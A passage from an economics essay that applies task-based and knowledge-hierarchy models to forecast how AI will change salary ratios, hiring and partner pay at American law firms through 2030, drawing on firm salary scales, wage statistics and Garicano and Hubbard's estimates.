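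Early research by Kim and Koning and others, reported by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, suggests that startups organized around AI from the start are leaner, more technical and more senior than other young firms. The hierarchy model predicts small, senior teams if solvers supervise agents instead of juniors, and a task-based model predicts them if AI does the junior tasks. These startups probably attract unusual people, so they are a poor guide to how a large accounting firm will change.

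Researchers could collect better data on layers without much difficulty. Michael Ewens and Xavier Giroud have reconstructed the layers of large American companies from online résumés, and the French employment records that Caliendo and colleagues used could be checked to see whether firms have dropped layers since 2022. Personnel systems usually record each employee's manager, so payroll companies may already be able to calculate how many people each manager supervises. Counting the AI agents that each senior worker runs would require a new survey question.

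## A forecast for one occupation: lawyers in American firms

Law is a convenient occupation for trying out the five forecasting steps because associates and partners form a visible hierarchy, large firms publicize their pay scales, and economists have estimated how much the hierarchy adds to lawyers' pay inequality. This forecast runs to 2030.

### Step 1: the pay gaps

Large firms pay associates on a common scale that rises with each year of service. Milbank, a large New York firm, raised its scale in June 2026, and Cravath, Swaine & Moore followed in November. The new market rate is $235,000 for first-year associates and $455,000 for senior ones (Henderson 2026, *BigLaw boosts bonuses, pay for associates creating new market rate*), a ratio of 1.9. Cravath's year-end and special bonuses add between $26,000 and $155,000. If the largest bonuses go to the most senior associates, the ratio including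 bonuses is about 2.3.

The gap between associates and partners is far larger. LawFuel's *Big Law Salary Scale 2026* (2026) puts partner profits at up to $12 million, or 26 times a senior associate's salary and 51 times a first-year's. That figure is from the very top of the market, and part of it is a return on owning the firm.

Among all employed lawyers in May 2025, the 10th percentile of pay was $78,360, the median $159,670 and the 90th percentile $351,600, according to Office Blues, a website that republishes official wage data. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th was therefore 4.5.

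A year earlier, the ratio seemed to be only 3.3. In May 2024, the lowest-paid tenth of lawyers earned less than $72,780 and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $239,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But $239,200 was the highest figure the survey published, so the true 90th percentile could have been much higher. Comparing the two years suggests that lawyers' pay inequality jumped by a third, but most of the change probably comes from the survey's reporting rules.

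The official figures also leave out partners who own unincorporated firms. *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016), which includes partners, reports that a lawyer in private practice at the 90th percentile earned 3.3 times the median in 1992. In the 2025 data on employed lawyers, the same ratio is 2.2. The two groups differ in other ways, since the 2025 data include government lawyers, but a forecast about partners needs another source.

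The forecast therefore covers two measures. One is the ratio of senior associates' to first-years' salaries, now 1.9. The other is the ratio of 95th-percentile to median pay among all lawyers in private practice, including partners.

### Step 2: what the firms' AI does

Some of the AI in law firms only gives advice. Vorys, Sater, Seymour and Pease, an Ohio firm, built AI "personas" of 19 of its partners so that associates can consult them without interrupting the partners, according to Above the Law's *RAISES!!!* (2026). In the hierarchy model, these personas are assistant-only AI in the solver's role.

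Other systems, such as the legal AI product Harvey, produce the work. Firms are also investing in their own systems. LawFuel's *BigLaw's AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that Kirkland & Ellis is spending $500 million on one, and LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts in September. These investments show that firms take AI seriously, but spending is a poor measure of what a system can do unsupervised.

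The Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent now passes 41 percent of projects, is a better measure but only a rough guide to law, because it leaves out direct client contact. A firm could get a better number by giving files from its own closed cases to both an AI system and second-year associates, then having partners grade the results without knowing who produced them. The firm should also record how often the AI flagged the problems it couldn't solve, because the hierarchy model assumes it always flags them.

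Professional rules limit the AI's autonomy less than they seem to. When a party has a lawyer, federal courts require a lawyer's signature on its filings, and the ABA Journal has reported that two Justice Department lawyers face potential discipline over their use of AI. AI therefore can't take a case to court alone. But when AI writes a brief and a partner corrects and signs it, the partner is using the AI as a worker, which makes the AI autonomous in the model.

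The rules do add checking time. In the earlier calculation for an AI at 0.41, the best person no longer gained from supervising agents once checking took more than about 8 percent of the time a person would need to do the work. A partner who has to verify every citation in a brief could easily exceed that.

### Step 3: the task-based forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists lawyers' duties as advising and representing clients, communicating with clients, colleagues and judges, researching and interpreting the law, presenting facts and preparing documents. AI can already do much of the research and document preparation. Firms give these tasks mostly to juniors, so in Autor and Thompson's terms AI is taking over the less expert part of the job.

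In their model, this raises average pay in the occupation. The opposite case, in which AI takes over the hardest tasks and many newcomers enter, is less likely in law than elsewhere because becoming a lawyer usually takes seven years of study after high school and a bar exam, and AI changes neither requirement. The pay gap between lawyers then depends mainly on who is better at the tasks that remain.

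To fit the formula from the two-lawyer example to the new salary scale, suppose again that drafting and judgment count equally and that a senior associate is 1.25 times as good as a first-year at drafting. To earn 1.94 times as much as the first-year, she must be 3 times as good at judgment, because √(1.25 × 3) ≈ 1.94. The last column shows what a first-year would earn if the senior salary stayed at $455,000.

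| What AI does | Senior-to-first-year ratio | First-year salary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | $235,000 |
| Takes over half of the drafting | 2.2 | $203,000 |
| Takes over half of the drafting and cuts the lead in judgment from 3 to 2 | 1.7 | $266,000 |
| Takes over all of the drafting | 3.0 | $152,000 |
| Takes over all of the drafting and cuts the lead in judgment from 3 to 2 | 2.0 | $228,000 |

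AI doing half of the drafting seems a reasonable guess for 2030, since someone still has to find out what the client wants and fit the document to it. That gives a range of 1.7 to 2.2. Raising the assumed lead in drafting from 1.25 to 1.5 lowers the second row only from 2.2 to 2.1. How much AI improves juniors' judgment matters more, because it determines whether the gap widens or narrows.

The calculation assumes that firms pay associates what they produce in the current year. But a first-year's salary is partly an investment in a future senior associate, and firms copy each other's salary scales. A firm that cut its starting salary to $203,000 would lose its best applicants to competitors. Paying $235,000 to fewer people would be easier, so the task-based forecast also implies smaller first-year classes.

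The ratio does not measure the level of pay, and Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts that total pay will grow more slowly in legal work than in most other fields.

### Step 4: how much hierarchy has added to lawyers' pay

In *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) estimated how much partners gain from having associates. They used confidential data from the 1992 Census of Services on 9,283 law offices, including each office's revenue, number of partners and associates, and associates' pay. The data didn't include partners' earnings, so they estimated them by subtracting employees' pay and an estimate of overhead costs from each office's revenue.

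They assumed that a partner with n associates brings in:

team revenue = value of the partner's work alone × (n + 1)^θ

The exponent θ (theta) measures how much time teamwork wastes, and a lower θ means more waste. If θ is 1, a partner and one associate produce twice what the partner would alone, and if θ is 0, the associate adds nothing.

Garicano and Hubbard inferred θ from how many associates partners chose to hire. A partner keeps hiring until the next associate costs as much as she adds in revenue, which under this formula is θ times the average revenue per lawyer. So θ equals the cost of one more associate divided by the average revenue per lawyer. In offices with associates, one more associate cost about $139,000 on average, including support staff, benefits and office space. Average revenue per lawyer, after subtracting overhead that grows with revenue, was $204,000. The ratio of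 these averages is 0.68, and the full estimate, which allows for differences between offices, is 0.71.

A partner's first associate therefore raised the team's output by 64 percent, since 2^0.71 is 1.64. The estimated exponent varies by field and is about 0.87 for corporate law offices and 0.50 for offices that represent injured plaintiffs.

Dividing each team's revenue by (n + 1)^θ gives what the partner would have earned without associates. Garicano and Hubbard compared these earnings with actual earnings.

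| Ratio of 95th-percentile to median pay, 1992 | Without hierarchy | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| All lawyers in private practice | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Lawyers in business offices, and in litigation offices | about 3.0 | about 4.2 |
| Lawyers in offices serving individuals | slightly below 5.6 | 5.6 |

Hierarchy raised pay at the 95th percentile by 31 percent and left the median unchanged. It made almost no difference in offices that serve individuals, handling matters such as wills and divorces. Hierarchy also raised the industry's output per lawyer by at least 30 percent.

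The comparison holds fixed which clients go to which lawyers. If hierarchies disappeared, clients would presumably get better at taking hard problems straight to expert lawyers, which would change these numbers. Census confidentiality rules also prevented Garicano and Hubbard from reporting pay above the 95th percentile, where they found that hierarchy mattered even more.

Their other study repeated the exercise for 1977, 1982 and 1987. Between 1977 and 1992, θ rose from 0.57 to 0.71 and the ratio of 95th-percentile to median pay rose from 3.5 to 4.8. Growth in the number of associates per partner accounted for 38 percent of the increase in that pay ratio, and the rest had other causes, such as rising demand for the most skilled lawyers. The same growth accounted for 69 percent of the increase in the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 90th, so hierarchy mainly widened the gap between the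 very best-paid lawyers and other well-paid ones.

Teamwork may have become less wasteful partly because of Lexis, a computer service for searching case law. An associate with Lexis could find relevant cases without asking a partner where to look. Garicano and Hubbard compared 11 states whose case law was on Lexis by late 1976 with the rest. In 1982, θ was about 7 percent higher in large offices in the early states than in large offices elsewhere, beyond any difference between small offices in the two groups. This gap did not appear in 1977, before most firms had the service, or in 1987, when every state's law was available. The early states contain most of the big legal markets, so Garicano and Hubbard treat the result as only suggestive.

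Lexis is the closest precedent for an AI assistant, and it seems to have helped lawyers at the top of the profession. In the hierarchy model's basic case of assistant-only AI, by contrast, top pay falls by 21 percent if the AI's knowledge is 0.85. The Lexis precedent fits better with the variant in which associates ask the AI first and then a partner, so each partner can support more associates.

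### What the hierarchy model predicts for partners

The 1992 estimates allow a rough forecast of partners' pay. Suppose AI cuts the cost of an associate's worth of delegated work by 28 percent, from $139,000 to $100,000 in 1992 dollars. The table applies the formula, with θ = 0.71, to three partners whose solo work is worth different amounts, and ignores fixed office costs.

| Value of partner's work alone | Associates or equivalent, before | Partner's earnings, before | Associates or equivalent, after | Partner's earnings, after |
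|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0 | $150,000 | 0.2 | $151,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.1 | $200,000 | 2.4 | $237,000 |
| $250,000 | 1.3 | $271,000 | 6.2 | $395,000 |

The best partner's earnings rise by 46 percent and the weakest partner's by less than 1 percent, so the ratio of their earnings grows from 1.8 to 2.6. AI that does juniors' work could therefore widen the gaps between partners in a law firm as well as the gap between partners and associates.

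The effect is too large to believe. A team of six is far outside the data, since 95 percent of lawyers in 1992 had no more than 1.67 associates each. The table also assumes that fees stay the same however much work the partners take on.

Neither family of models includes bargaining over fees, which is a particular problem for lawyers because law firms sell associates' time at a markup. Davis Polk billed second-year associates at $1,410 an hour in a 2026 bankruptcy case, according to Above the Law. At that rate, 167 hours cover a first-year's salary. If AI does in ten minutes what an associate did in ten hours, the partner keeps the profit only if the client agrees to pay for something other than hours.

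In the example of Ide and Talamàs's model with a helping cost of 1/2, solvers supported between 2 and 8.5 workers, far more than partners did in 1992. Part of the difference is that partners also handle cases themselves, but the helping cost in law is probably higher than 1/2. Ide and Talamàs's result that the best people always gain from autonomous AI holds only when the helping cost is below 3/4. The forecast that star partners will gain is therefore less secure in law than in the example, and least secure in fields like personal injury, where θ is low.

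Garicano and Hubbard's results suggest a more cautious range. If AI assistants answered associates' questions so well that partners gained nothing from having associates, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median would fall by about a quarter, for example from 4.8 to 3.7. If AI added as much to top pay as growth in associates per partner did from 1977 to 1992, the ratio would rise by about 14 percent. For the ratio to rise by about 30 percent, AI would have to add as much to top pay as the whole hierarchy did in 1992.

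### Step 5: what has happened so far

Starting salaries have risen, whereas a simple automation forecast implies that they would fall. The raises are recent and may have little to do with AI. Above the Law describes Milbank's raise as a response to the cost of living. Competition from AI companies can't explain much of the increase, because they hired 46 lawyers from the 200 largest firms in the first half of 2026, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026), and those firms employ well over 100,000.

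The first firms to match Milbank's raise were all litigation firms, while firms that mainly handle corporate deals held back, according to LawFuel's *Litigation Won The First Round Of The 2026 Pay War* (2026). Contract work is easier to hand to AI than courtroom advocacy, so both kinds of model suggest that deal firms would be less eager to raise juniors' pay. But Cravath and Cleary Gottlieb, which both do a great deal of corporate work, had also raised pay by November, and a five-month delay is weak evidence for either kind of model.

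The evidence on hiring is mixed. Law graduates of 2025 had near-record employment rates, and large firms hired more of them than any other kind of employer, according to Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires*. By September 2026, LawFuel was reporting that large firms were cutting junior lawyers. Both reports could be right, because large firms choose most of their first-years from summer programs and make the offers a year or more before graduation. Hiring from the class of 2025 therefore mostly reflects what firms expected in 2023 and 2024, when AI agents could finish almost no projects alone. The classes of 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test of how AI affects hiring.

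Firms still seem to want juniors who can use AI. Ropes & Gray gives its juniors 400 hours to learn it, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). That is about a fifth of a 1,900-hour working year, and a firm that expected to need few associates would be unlikely to pay for it. The same article reports that AT&T is cutting the number of law firms it uses, so some of the largest clients may be buying less outside advice, or at least buying it from fewer firms.

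Partner profits are high, but they were high before AI. LawFuel's scale tops out at $12 million, and the headline of Rubino (2026), *When Your Partners Are Making $9 Million*, refers to a litigation firm that matched Milbank. Testing the hierarchy model requires each firm's change in profits and its change in associates per partner. Garicano and Hubbard's estimates stop at 1992 because the Census later dropped its question about lawyers' fields, which they needed to estimate partners' earnings reliably.

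### The forecast, with conditions

| If, by 2030 | Senior-to-first-year salary ratio (now 1.9) | Change in 95th-percentile-to-median ratio | First-year classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mainly answers questions and improves juniors' judgment | 1.7 to 1.9 | −25% to +15% | About as large as now |
| AI does about half of the drafting and clients order much more work | 1.9 to 2.2 | +15% to +30% | Somewhat smaller |
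| AI does nearly all of the drafting and clients order little more work | 2.0 to 3.0 | Unclear | Much smaller |

The second row looks most likely for large business and litigation firms, because AI agents have quickly become better at finishing work and firms are spending heavily on systems that produce documents. The weakest part of this forecast is its assumption about demand for legal work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of lawyers to grow only 4 percent between 2024 and 2034, and it expects price competition to make firms reconsider how they staff projects. If clients mostly want the same work for less money, the third row applies. The median could then rise simply because firms employ fewer juniors, while partners compete for a limited number of cases, so the ratio could rise or fall.

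The hierarchy model gives almost no forecast for law offices that serve individuals, because hierarchy adds little to pay there. These offices are therefore a useful comparison group. If pay gaps widen as much among divorce lawyers as among corporate lawyers, hierarchy is probably not the cause.

The task-based forecast of a wider pay gap would be wrong if, by 2030, AI were writing most first drafts at large firms but first-year classes were still as large as in 2025 and the salary ratio was still 1.9 or lower. A forecast of a narrower gap assumes that AI improves juniors' judgment, so it would be wrong if first-years using AI scored no closer to senior associates on the closed-case test than first-years without it.

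The hierarchy model's forecast of higher top pay would be wrong if the profits of partners who supervise many AI agents grew no faster than those of partners who kept human teams. The opposite forecast, that AI assistants will reduce top pay, depends on associates taking their questions to the AI. Vorys could check this from its partners' time sheets. If the 19 partners with AI personas spend fewer hours advising associates but earn as much as before, because they support more associates or handle more cases, AI's effect is closer to that of Lexis than to the basic assistant-only case.
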